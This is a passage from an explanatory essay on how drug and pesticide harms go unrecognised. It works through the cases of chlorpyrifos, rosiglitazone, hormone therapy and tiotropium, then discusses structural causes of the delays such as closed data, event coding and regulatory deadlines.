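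Mie and Rudén (2023) then made a wider comparison in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*. They identified 35 studies of developing animals that companies had submitted to the EPA and that could be checked against the matching European files. Nine of the 35 (26%) were missing from the European files. EU law requires applicants to submit every safety study they have performed. The comparison cannot show whether a company left a study out deliberately, and it cannot find studies that companies withheld from both authorities.

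European reviewers had the chlorpyrifos study and could have calculated the cerebellum ratios themselves. More time, better statistics or an outside reanalysis can correct a misreading, but they can't help if a company has withheld the study. Someone first has to find out that it exists, for example by comparing what the company has sent to different regulators.

A company can also submit a study with measurements missing. In a 2015 study of the related insecticide chlorpyrifos-methyl, 40 of the 80 planned measurements of cerebellum height were missing. The makers replied that a pathologist who did not know the dose groups had excluded brain sections cut at the wrong place or angle. This is a legitimate reason, since a badly cut section gives a misleading height. But three of the four groups of young rats had fewer than six usable measurements, the minimum in a current test guideline, so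 the study cannot show that chlorpyrifos-methyl leaves the cerebellum unharmed.

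## Rosiglitazone, hormone therapy and tiotropium: reanalyses that were disputed or overturned

A placebo-controlled trial eventually confirmed the danger that outsiders had found in the pooled rofecoxib data, but other reanalyses have had less clear outcomes. Researchers still disagree about whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, almost twenty years after an outside analysis reported that it did. In 1997 many doctors disbelieved an analysis that found no sign that hormone replacement therapy protected the heart, but a much larger trial later supported that finding. In 2008 researchers linked a group of inhaled drugs for lung disease to heart attacks and deaths, but large trials of the most prominent one, tiotropium, did not confirm the link.

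### The 2007 analysis of rosiglitazone

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GSK sold as Avandia, in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The early trials were too small to show what it did to the heart, although cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes. European regulators first rejected the drug, then approved it in 2000. They also asked for the long-term trial of heart disease and deaths that became known as RECORD, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs.

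Before that trial finished, Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug, each lasting more than 24 weeks, in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. Thirty-five came from GSK's online register of trial results, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. GSK had agreed to open the register in 2004 to settle the New York attorney general's lawsuit over the antidepressant paroxetine.

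Nissen and Wolski reported an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks on rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for deaths from cardiovascular causes (0.98 to 2.74). The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. For rare events it is almost the same as the relative risk.

Nissen and Wolski compared the rosiglitazone and control groups within each trial instead of adding up the totals across trials, which can mislead when trials divide their patients unequally. The raw totals seem to contradict the first result, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 people on rosiglitazone (5.5 per 1,000) and 72 among 12,283 in the control groups (5.9 per 1,000). But a long trial called ADOPT had about twice as many controls as rosiglitazone patients, which raised the overall control rate.

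They also found similar odds ratios against placebo and against other drugs. This made it unlikely that the result arose because the comparison drugs protected the heart, which had been the main dispute about naproxen in the rofecoxib case. They had only summary counts, so they could not tell when a heart attack happened, whether the same patient later died, or how each trial had defined a heart attack. They warned that reclassifying a few events could change the odds ratios. Nissen disclosed research funding from several drug companies, including Takeda, which made the rival drug pioglitazone.

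### What GSK and the FDA already knew

GSK had done a similar analysis. On 4 August 2006, according to Patient Care, the company asked the FDA to add a warning about myocardial ischaemic events, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. Its pooled data showed such events in 1.99% of patients on rosiglitazone and 1.51% of the others, an increase of about 30%. The FDA confirmed to Congress in 2007 that GSK had given it a pooled analysis of 42 trials in August 2006. The agency had already added a warning in April 2006 about heart attacks and chest pain in patients with heart failure, after a single trial found a difference that was not statistically significant.

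The maker and the regulator therefore had an estimate close to Nissen and Wolski's about nine months before the public did. They had noticed the excess but had not decided whether it was real. According to ITN, GSK told reporters in 2007 that more rigorous studies had not confirmed it.

A two-year inquiry by the US Senate Finance Committee concluded that GSK had known of possible heart attack risks years before the evidence became public (Ortutay, 2010, *Senate report*). According to PLOS's *The numbers are the numbers*, a peer reviewer leaked Nissen and Wolski's manuscript to the company while the journal was still considering it. GSK rejected any allegation of concealment in *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*. The company said it had voluntarily sent data on the drug's heart effects to the FDA in 2005, as Drug Discovery and Development reported.

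In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased heart risk with rosiglitazone, and later that year the agency added a boxed warning.

### Trials in which nobody had a heart attack

Nissen and Wolski excluded six eligible trials because no one in them had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease. Critics said this exaggerated the danger. To see why it might, suppose 6 of 1,000 people on a drug and 3 of 1,000 controls have heart attacks in one trial, and no one in either group does in a second trial of the same size.

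| | Odds ratio | Extra heart attacks per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | About 2 | 3 |
| Second trial | Cannot be calculated (0 ÷ 0) | 0 |
| Both together | About 2 | 1.5 |

An analyst who uses odds ratios has to leave out the second trial, whereas one who uses risk differences can include it and gets half the effect. Both summaries are correct, but odds ratios measure the relative effect and risk differences the absolute effect. If a drug doubles a very small risk, a short trial in healthy people will often have no events. Such a trial provides almost no evidence about whether the risk doubled, but it does show that few such people are likely to be harmed.

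Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, tested how much choices like this mattered. They found 12 trials on GSK's website that met the criteria but had no relevant events, and added them to the original 42. Using risk differences, they got a p-value of 0.06 for heart attacks, compared with 0.03 in the original analysis.

In some trials, the groups differed in more than rosiglitazone, because the controls took another diabetes drug or some of the rosiglitazone patients took a second one. The case against the drug grew stronger when Friedrich and his colleagues kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference. The odds ratios rose, with p-values of 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for cardiovascular deaths. Even after including the trials without events, they estimated from these comparisons that the drug caused one extra heart attack for every 476 patients,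 with an interval from 244 to 10,000.

The rules for counting heart attacks also affected the results. Singh, Loke and a colleague published another pooled analysis of rosiglitazone in 2007, which covered four longer trials and found a significant increase in heart attacks (p = 0.02). They counted only serious events in one trial and only heart attacks that led to a hospital stay in another. Friedrich and colleagues called these choices reasonable but noted that each one raised the estimate. With Nissen and Wolski's rules and only the RECORD heart attacks that reviewers had confirmed, the p-value rose to 0.07.

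Some analysts keep trials without events by adding half an event to every cell of the table, a step known as a continuity correction. This can create a false effect when the groups differ in size. If a trial has 300 people on the drug, 100 controls and no heart attacks, the correction gives rates of 0.5 in 300 and 0.5 in 100, so the drug appears to prevent two-thirds of heart attacks. A better correction adds 0.75 of an event to the larger group and 0.25 to the smaller, which makes the rates equal. Since many rosiglitazone trials had more people on the drug than in the control group, the simple correction tended to make the drug look safer than it was.

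In 2007, George Diamond and his colleagues pooled the trials in several other ways and got lower odds ratios, HealthDay reported. The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant in their reanalysis, but that all the pooled analyses it covered showed a trend towards harm. A p-value of 0.03 is only slightly stronger evidence than one of 0.06, so the dispute over trials without events received more attention than its effect on the evidence justified.

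Bias from patients dropping out could be more serious. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials that the FDA considered in 2010. In 66% of them, the dropout rate was higher in the control group than in the rosiglitazone group. If investigators stop recording events when a patient drops out, they follow the rosiglitazone group for longer and will find more heart attacks in it even if the drug is harmless. Correcting for this requires the date of each event, which GSK's register did not include.

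### The RECORD trial and the FDA's change of course

The RECORD trial, which was meant to settle the question, compared rosiglitazone plus one older drug with a combination of two older drugs in 4,447 people with diabetes. After Nissen and Wolski's article appeared, the trial's investigators published early results in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007). They found more than twice as much heart failure in the rosiglitazone group as in the comparison group, but too few heart attacks to draw a conclusion.

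The final results covered an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions combined. A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk but accounts for when events happen. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63.

RECORD neither confirmed nor refuted Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 1.43 for heart attacks, because its confidence interval extended to 1.63 and included that estimate. Some later accounts nevertheless say that the trial found no increase in heart attacks. The combined outcome was more reassuring, although unrelated hospital admissions could have diluted an effect on heart attacks. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have influenced decisions about whom to admit to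 hospital or which events to report.

In 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone. The FDA kept it on the market but allowed patients to get it only from certain mail-order pharmacies. The agency then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to review the RECORD data again. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that Duke confirmed the original findings, and in 2013 the FDA withdrew its restrictions. Few American doctors were still prescribing the drug by then.

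### What participant-level data added

GSK began sharing its participant-level data with outside researchers in 2013. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. They added summary data from another 103 trials and analysed the data in several ways they had specified in advance.

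The combined risk of heart attack, heart failure or death was higher on rosiglitazone, with an odds ratio of 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61). Most of the excess came from heart failure, which had an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) and which the FDA had warned about since 2001. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.15, but it was based on only 25 deaths and the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 2.41. The result for heart attacks depended on both the data and the method.

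| Data | Method | Odds ratio for heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant-level | Peto, as in 2007 | 1.30 | 1.02 to 1.67 |
| Participant-level | Mantel-Haenszel, half-event correction | 1.25 | 0.99 to 1.60 |
| Participant-level | Random effects, half-event correction | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Participant-level and summary | Peto | 1.19 | 0.96 to 1.48 |
| Participant-level and summary | Random effects, half-event correction | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |
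| The same, plus trials without heart attacks | Random effects, half-event correction | 1.08 | 0.89 to 1.31 |

The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each trial and how they treat a trial with heart attacks in only one group. Changing the method while keeping the same data moved the estimate from 1.30 to 1.17. Including trials with no heart attacks, which was much disputed in 2007, moved it only from 1.09 to 1.08.

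Wallach and colleagues used the random-effects method for their main results, although they acknowledged that such methods perform poorly when events are rare. Friedrich's team had cited simulations in which such methods made effects look smaller than they were. In a preprint of the same paper, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2019) had used the Mantel-Haenszel method for their main result and reported a 39% increase in the combined outcome, compared with 33% in the published article. Neither figure is dishonest, but a reader of only one version would not know how much the choice of method affected the result.

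Wallach's team also found more heart attacks in the participant-level records than in GSK's summaries for 26 of the 29 trials that earlier analysts had pooled from those summaries. Yet the two sources gave broadly similar odds ratios when the team analysed the same trials. The lower estimates in the table therefore came mostly from adding other trials, which were generally small and less reliable. Some of those trials may also have recruited healthier patients after the 2007 warning made investigators more cautious.

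A modest increase in heart attacks seems more likely than not, since every estimate in the table is above 1, but no analysis has established it. There is therefore no sound way to calculate a detection lag for the harm that Nissen and Wolski reported. Their article still changed how companies test diabetes drugs. In 2008 the FDA told manufacturers that before approval they should rule out an 80% increase in major cardiovascular events, and that it might require further trials unless they could rule out a 30% increase. According to AJMC, one of the resulting trials unexpectedly showed in 2015 that a newer class of diabetes drugs had a positive effect on heart failure.

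### Hormone therapy before the Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s millions of American women took oestrogen, alone or with a progestogen, after menopause. Many doctors expected it to prevent heart disease as well as relieve hot flashes, largely because women who took hormones in observational studies had fewer heart attacks. But women who choose hormone therapy may be healthier to begin with, a problem that randomised trials avoid.

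Elina Hemminki and Klim McPherson pooled 22 small existing trials, with 4,124 women in total, in *Impact of postmenopausal hormone therapy on cardiovascular events and cancer* (1997). The original investigators were studying other outcomes, such as bone density, and had mentioned heart problems only in passing. The odds ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 3.95. Many doctors did not believe that a few incidental events could outweigh large observational studies.

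The result was very weak evidence of harm, because the interval includes both a halving and a near quadrupling of the risk. It was stronger evidence against the claimed benefit. An odds ratio of 1.39 with this interval is about six times as likely if the true odds ratio is 1.3 as if hormones halve the risk. But it is only about twice as likely if the true odds ratio is 1.3 as if hormones reduce the risk by 30%, so a smaller benefit remained plausible.

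Hemminki and McPherson's result gave doctors reasonable grounds to stop prescribing hormones solely to protect the heart until a large trial reported. A doctor who gives a healthy woman a drug to prevent a future heart attack needs evidence that it does so, and the randomised trials provided none. The result could not justify withdrawing hormones from women who took them to relieve hot flashes. Investigators had been enrolling women in a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, since 1993.

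HERS, an earlier and smaller trial, tested combined hormones in women who already had heart disease and found no overall effect on coronary events (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.80 to 1.22). The ratio was 1.52 in the first year and had fallen to 0.67 by the fourth and fifth years. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* cautions against reading this as early harm followed by later benefit. If hormones cause heart attacks in the most vulnerable women during the first year, the women who remain in the hormone group will be at lower risk than those on placebo, even if the treatment doesn't protect them.

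In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of combined hormones early. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* gives a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) for coronary heart disease and 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) for stroke. Hemminki and McPherson's estimate of 1.39 was close to the ratio for coronary heart disease, but this was partly luck because their confidence interval was so wide.

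Later analyses supported doubts about a benefit from hormone therapy more than a general increase in heart attacks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, pooled 10 trials with 38,908 women. They found a relative risk of 1.07 for coronary events on combined therapy and interpreted this as no effect. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, the randomised trials showed more strokes and about 70% more clots in the veins, while the observational studies still showed about 21% fewer heart attacks.

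### Age at first use and the boxed warnings

The women in the trials were older and had more existing disease than those in the observational studies. In the Women's Health Initiative the average age was 63, and most participants had passed menopause more than ten years earlier. In analyses by age, the extra heart disease appeared mainly among the older women. Hormones might therefore damage diseased arteries but do little harm to healthier ones, or even benefit them.

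This idea could explain why the two kinds of study disagree, but the evidence for it is weaker than the overall trial result. Younger women have few heart attacks, so a comparison restricted to them has low statistical power.

In 2003 the FDA had put a boxed warning on hormone products that applied to women of all ages. Prescriptions fell sharply, even among women in early menopause. Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reports that in November 2025 the agency announced it would remove the warning from more than 20 products, citing studies that found few risks when women start treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA (2026) approved the first six new labels on 12 February 2026 and said that randomised studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start within ten years of menopause.

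The labels still mention most of the risks. Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) reports that cardiovascular disease and breast cancer stay in the ordinary warnings section. Systemic products that contain only oestrogen keep the boxed warning because they can cause cancer of the womb lining. On 30 October 2026 the FDA approved similar changes for three more oestrogen patches, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

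Some experts objected that the FDA should have asked its independent advisers to consider the change in public. JoAnn Manson of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Associated Press' *FDA to Remove Warnings on Hormone Therapies for Menopause*, thought the evidence for broad health benefits was less conclusive than the FDA's commissioner had claimed. She still supported removing the boxed warning, because doing so could help women and doctors make more individual decisions. Her position fits the evidence well, since a trial in women with an average age of 63 is a poor basis for deterring a 50-year-old with severe hot flashes from taking hormones, but doubts about her risk do not show that hormones will protect her heart.

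### Tiotropium: an alarm that large trials did not confirm

Tiotropium, an inhaled anticholinergic, relaxes the airways of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease often caused by smoking. In September 2008 Singh, Loke and Curt Furberg pooled 17 trials of inhaled anticholinergics and reported a relative risk of 1.58 (confidence interval 1.21 to 2.06) for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. If the drugs had no effect on this risk, chance would produce a difference at least this large in fewer than one in a thousand such analyses.

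A month later, investigators published UPLIFT, a four-year trial of 2,987 patients on tiotropium and 3,006 on placebo. According to *Tiotropium for the Treatment of Asthma*, the trial did not support a link between tiotropium and heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. A trial this long and large is better evidence than many short trials in which investigators recorded heart problems incidentally.

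Bias is a more plausible explanation than chance for the 2008 result. Patients on placebo get less relief from breathlessness and may leave a trial sooner, a problem that may also affect the rosiglitazone trials. A narrow confidence interval does not rule out this bias, because adding trials with the same bias narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

The dispute then turned to the Respimat, another inhaler from the same manufacturer, which delivers tiotropium as a mist. UPLIFT had tested the HandiHaler, which delivers a powder. Two pooled analyses and a large observational study linked the Respimat to a 30% to 50% increase in deaths. The manufacturer sponsored TIOSPIR, a trial of over 17,000 patients that compared the two inhalers for an average of 2.3 years and found similar rates of death and major cardiovascular events.

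TIOSPIR had no placebo group. If both inhalers were equally dangerous, it would have found no difference between them, so its evidence that the Respimat is safe depends on UPLIFT's finding that the HandiHaler was safe. *Cardiovascular safety of tiotropium Respimat vs HandiHaler in the routine clinical practice* adds that TIOSPIR excluded people with serious kidney disease, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly, and people with unstable or recent heart disease. UPLIFT also excluded people with similar heart conditions.

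*Cardiac safety of tiotropium in patients with cardiac events* addressed part of this gap. It examined patients who had a heart attack, heart failure or a disturbed heart rhythm during the UPLIFT trial, most of whom stayed in it. Later cardiac events and deaths were no more common on tiotropium than on placebo. This evidence is useful but weaker than a randomised comparison, because patients entered the analysis only after taking the drug or placebo for some time. The alarm about tiotropium was false for the kinds of patients the trials enrolled, but the evidence is more limited for those at highest risk.

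### How many alarms would be false

A researcher who searches old trial data for harms should expect some false alarms even if every analysis is unbiased. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 pairings of a product with a possible harm, such as tiotropium with heart attacks, and 20 of the harms are real. Each test has a 60% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is none.

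The tests will detect 12 of the 20 real harms (0.60 × 20) and miss 8. They will also raise 49 false alarms among the 980 harmless pairs (0.05 × 980), so only 12 of the 61 alarms, about one in five, will be real. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level would raise fewer false alarms of harm, because half of its false results point towards a benefit. With the same power, it would raise about 25, and about a third of its alarms of harm would be real.

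The share depends heavily on how many of the suspected harms are real and on what regulators do after the first alarm. The shares below are calculated from unrounded numbers.

| Way of screening 1,000 pairs | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real harms, 5% level | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 20 real harms, 1% level | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| 20 real harms, 5% level, then a second test in new data | 7 | 2 | 75% |
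| 200 real harms, 5% level | 120 | 40 | 75% |

The stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but also lowers the power of each test from 60% to about 33%, so it misses 13 of the 20 real harms. A second test in new data misses about as many real harms but removes far more of the false alarms. The last row covers a search limited to harms that researchers already had good reason to suspect, for example because of how the drug works or an earlier trial.

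The figures in all four rows apply only if the analyst chose one method in advance. If the analyst instead tried several methods and reported the most striking result, and this raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% without improving the power, the first row would have 98 false alarms, and only 11% of its alarms would be real.

An alarm with a one-in-five chance of being right can still justify a response that places little burden on anyone. Regulators could ask the maker for the dates when patients in the trials had events or dropped out, or tell doctors about the uncertainty. Withdrawing the product is harder to justify when patients benefit from it. *Tiotropium's cost-effectiveness for the treatment of COPD* reports that patients on tiotropium in UPLIFT had about 14% fewer flare-ups. Patients would have lost that benefit if regulators had banned the drug because of the 2008 analysis.

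## Why the harms went unseen

The table compares the cases in which a real or suspected effect took years to gain acceptance. It leaves out tiotropium because large trials did not confirm the drug's suspected harm. The hormone therapy row is more about a missing benefit than a harm.

| Product and effect | Data sufficient | Effect recognised | Detection lag | What blocked recognition | What opened the data |
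|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES: miscarriage, premature birth | 1953 | 1978 | 25 years | The investigators asked only whether the drug helped | They published their figures |
| Rofecoxib: heart attacks | End of 2000, or 2004 by a stricter standard | 2004 | Almost 4 years, or none | The naproxen explanation; the choice of trials and events to pool | FDA files; lawsuits against Merck |
| Antidepressants in young people: suicidal thoughts and behaviour | Uncertain; Study 329's eight-week phase ended in 1997 | 2004 | About 7 years, counting from Study 329 | Small trials; misleading names for events | An FDA review of the companies' trials |
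| Chlorpyrifos: smaller cerebellum in rat pups | 1998 | 2018 to 2019 | About 20 years, if the finding is real | The laboratory did not compare the cerebellum with brain weight | A freedom of information request |
| Rosiglitazone: heart attacks | Unsettled | Unsettled | Cannot be calculated | GSK and the FDA kept their early analyses to themselves | A register that GSK opened to settle a lawsuit |
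| Hormone therapy: no protection for the heart | 1997, weakly | 2002 | About 5 years | Doctors trusted observational studies | Small trials of other outcomes |

Difficult statistics explain little of the delays. The two longest lags were for DES and chlorpyrifos, which needed the simplest analysis. Researchers had to combine many trials for rofecoxib, yet its lag was under four years because Merck, the FDA and outside cardiologists were already arguing about heart attacks in 2001.

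Six other causes are more plausible. Each can be tested by asking whether people would have recognised the harm sooner if that cause alone had been removed. The answers below are judgements and cover only the four cases with a claimed delay in recognising a harm.

| Cause | DES | Rofecoxib | Antidepressants | Chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to look for harm | Probably | No | Perhaps | Unlikely |
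| Reviewers judged trials singly | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| The data were closed | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Coding or counting hid the events | No | Perhaps | Probably | Probably |
| Reviewers accepted an untested rival explanation | No | Probably | No | No |
| Those who judged had reasons to approve | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

### Nobody had to look for harm

Stegenga argues that clinical research systematically underestimates harms at every stage, from the first tests in people to monitoring after approval. One reason is that regulators mainly demand evidence of benefit. The FDA requires two trials showing that a drug works, no matter how many the company has run, and these trials usually have little power to detect harm.

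Trial reports also give little space to harms. Stegenga cites a survey of 142 reports on psychiatric treatments, in which harms took up an average of a tenth of a page in the results. In a review of 133 trial reports published in leading medical journals in 2006, 27% had no information on severe adverse events, and 47% did not include the number of patients who had withdrawn because of adverse events.

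Stegenga also lists drugs, including rofecoxib, that looked safe in trials but harmful later. The list is weaker support for his thesis, because small trials would miss some rare harms even if nobody favoured the drug. To show a bias, he would also have to count the drugs whose suspected harms shrank or disappeared, as tiotropium's did.

One person assigned to look for harm from DES would probably have been enough to find it. The Chicago figures were in print, and anyone who compared the two groups for signs of harm could have seen that the women on DES did worse.

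Smegal was such a reader of the chlorpyrifos study, but the EPA still based its limit on the enzyme. The FDA had an Office of Drug Safety when Merck was selling rofecoxib, but the office's associate director, David Graham, told Congress in 2004 that the agency's drug centre treated safety after approval as "an afterthought". A reviewer who finds a harm also needs some power to make others respond, such as a right to demand further analysis from the company. That power has a drawback, because a wide search raises mostly false alarms when real harms are rare.

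### Trials judged one at a time

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on 28 January 1986. One of her explanations was "structural secrecy". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book, defines this as the way an organisation's structure keeps anyone from assembling the whole picture. Because people divide the work, each group sees only its own part, even when nobody is hiding anything.

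Each antidepressant maker could see the few suicidal events in its own trials but not those in its rivals'. Only a regulator could demand the records of all 24 trials, and a clear excess of suicidal events appeared only when FDA reviewers combined them.

Pooling the trials alone would not have been enough, because specialists first had to reclassify the events. Merck did pool its rofecoxib trials, and the result reassured the company. Rosiglitazone is the best example of pooling revealing what no single trial could, but researchers still disagree about whether the drug causes heart attacks.

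Structural secrecy does not fully explain even the Challenger disaster. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, in the hours before the launch, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather endangered the boosters' rubber seals. The information reached people who could have used it. Vaughan offered a second explanation for this, the "normalization of deviance". The seals had worn more than the design allowed on earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and engineers and managers had come to accept the damage.

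Merck knew about the heart attacks in its VIGOR drug trial, and GSK and the FDA had both seen more heart problems in patients taking rosiglitazone, so sharing the information more widely inside these organisations would not have changed much. They needed a rule for what to do about a worrying but uncertain result.

### Closed data

Stegenga's clearest example of secrecy is reboxetine, an antidepressant sold in Europe. Researchers who obtained all 13 trials found that data from 74% of the patients were unpublished. Seven trials compared the drug with placebo, and only one, which had a favourable result, was published. The other six, with almost ten times as many patients in total, showed no benefit. Most of the data comparing reboxetine with rival drugs showed that patients on reboxetine benefited less and had worse side effects.

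Secrecy about abandoned drugs can also make a new drug look safer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a drug is harmful depends on the new evidence and on how likely harm seemed beforehand. Suppose a trial result is three times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is harmless. A reviewer who starts with a 10% probability of harm should end with 25%. A reviewer who knows that half of similar drugs were harmful should start at 50% and end with 75%.

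Rosiglitazone belongs to a class in which more than 50 other drugs had failed clinical tests, many because they caused harm. The companies published few details of these failures. Stegenga is probably right that reviewers' starting estimates of harm are too low, but they should rise by less than this example suggests. Companies drop the drugs that look dangerous in early tests, so a drug that has passed those tests is likely to be safer than the average for its class.

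Opening the data would not have helped with DES, because Davis had offered the Chicago punch cards to anyone in 1953. The summary figures for chlorpyrifos published in 2000 suggested a smaller cerebellum in young females, but outsiders did not publish an analysis of the full report until 18 years later. For rofecoxib, earlier access to the placebo-controlled trials might have revealed the harm two or three years sooner, but after a correction for repeated testing, those trials did not establish it until 2004.

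Staff at the British and European medicines regulators defended keeping trial data secret by telling the journalist Ben Goldacre that outsiders might misread it, and gave the scandal over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an example. The false alarm about tiotropium shows that this risk is real, but outsiders also need the data to correct a bad analysis.

In 2007 the European regulator rejected researchers' request for unpublished data on the diet drugs orlistat and rimonabant, citing commercial interests and intellectual property. The European Ombudsman ruled against the regulator, which eventually gave the researchers 60 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Rimonabant left the market in 2009 because it increased the risk of psychiatric problems and suicide.

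### Coding and counting

The Hamilton scale, the main measuring instrument in the antidepressant trials, was also poor at detecting suicidal behaviour. It has one question on suicide, scored from 0 to 4. Stegenga points out that a patient with occasional suicidal thoughts can score 3, and so can one who thinks constantly of suicide and self-harms but has not attempted suicide. A patient could therefore get worse on a drug, going from occasional suicidal thoughts to constant ones and self-harm, without any change in the score.

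If the 2001 article on Study 329 had named the harms accurately, readers would have seen that more patients became suicidal on paroxetine than on placebo, and someone would probably have asked for the other trials sooner. The comparison missing from the chlorpyrifos study would have taken the laboratory almost no effort and would probably have prompted questions.

More precise terms create a different problem, because coders with so many terms to choose from can easily scatter one common harm across several lines of a table. The medical dictionary MedDRA has 24,289 "preferred terms" and 81,812 more detailed ones, according to *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (Wallach, Krumholz and Ross, 2021). The safest practice is to keep the doctor's original words, as SmithKline Beecham did, so that someone who does not know which treatment each patient received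 can regroup the events.

### Untested rival explanations

Merck could have tested its claim that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. A one-year trial in people with heart disease would have needed fewer participants than VIGOR, which had taken only about 14 months. If Merck had started one in mid-2001, results might have been available by early 2003, more than a year before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

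This is the only case of the four in which a rival explanation clearly caused a delay. The makers of chlorpyrifos blamed the fixative only after the 2018 reanalysis, so that argument cannot explain why nobody noticed the smaller cerebellum before then.

Demanding a large trial for every rival explanation would be wasteful, because many are correct, as one probably was for tiotropium. Regulators could reserve new trials for cases like rofecoxib, where the suspected harm is deadly and millions are taking the drug, and otherwise ask for the explanation to be checked against existing data.

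### Reasons to approve

Companies profit when reviewers find no harm, and they sometimes pressure people who disagree. In 1999 the diabetes researcher John Buse gave two talks arguing that rosiglitazone (Avandia) might endanger the heart. Stegenga quotes an email in which the maker's head of research considered suing Buse or launching "a well planned offensive on behalf of Avandia". Buse asked the company to "call off the dogs" and later said he was embarrassed to have given in. Nissen and Wolski published their analysis eight years after his talks.

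Regulators face a different pressure, which comes from deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency commits to reviewing applications by set dates. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. The researchers suspect that reviewers rush the last stage, when they settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing risks.

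In March 2008 Carpenter reported that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. After the FDA pointed out errors, he published revised figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or about 13 drugs and 11. The relative risk is about 3, with a confidence interval from roughly 1.4 to 6.5. With so few events, the four or five boxed warnings that Carpenter admitted omitting could noticeably change the result.

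In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data, correcting what they considered errors and adjusting for other differences between the drugs. They found that the link with deadlines was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's critics may discount this result, but the paper's objection is reasonable because a drug with doubtful safety data takes longer to review and is more likely to reach the deadline, even if the deadline itself does no harm.

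*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that Nicholas Downing and his colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline, in a group of drugs that partly overlaps with Carpenter's. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But this comparison doesn't directly test the effect of deadlines, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. Overall, the evidence that deadlines cause harm is suggestive but weak.

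CTV News lists rofecoxib among the drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline. More time would probably not have changed that decision much, because the VIGOR trial finished ten months after the approval. A wish to approve the drug can't explain the DES case either, because Dieckmann's team had concluded that DES was useless and still missed the harm.

Heavier penalties would help prevent only some of these failures. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that deterrence assumes people weigh the possible punishment when they decide, and ignores how an organisation shapes what they see as acceptable. On that view, the $3 billion GSK paid in 2012 should discourage deliberate misreporting more than honest misjudgement.

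### How common missed harms are

Downing and his colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% received a new boxed warning, prompted an FDA safety communication or were withdrawn for safety reasons. The first of these events came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news service ecancer.

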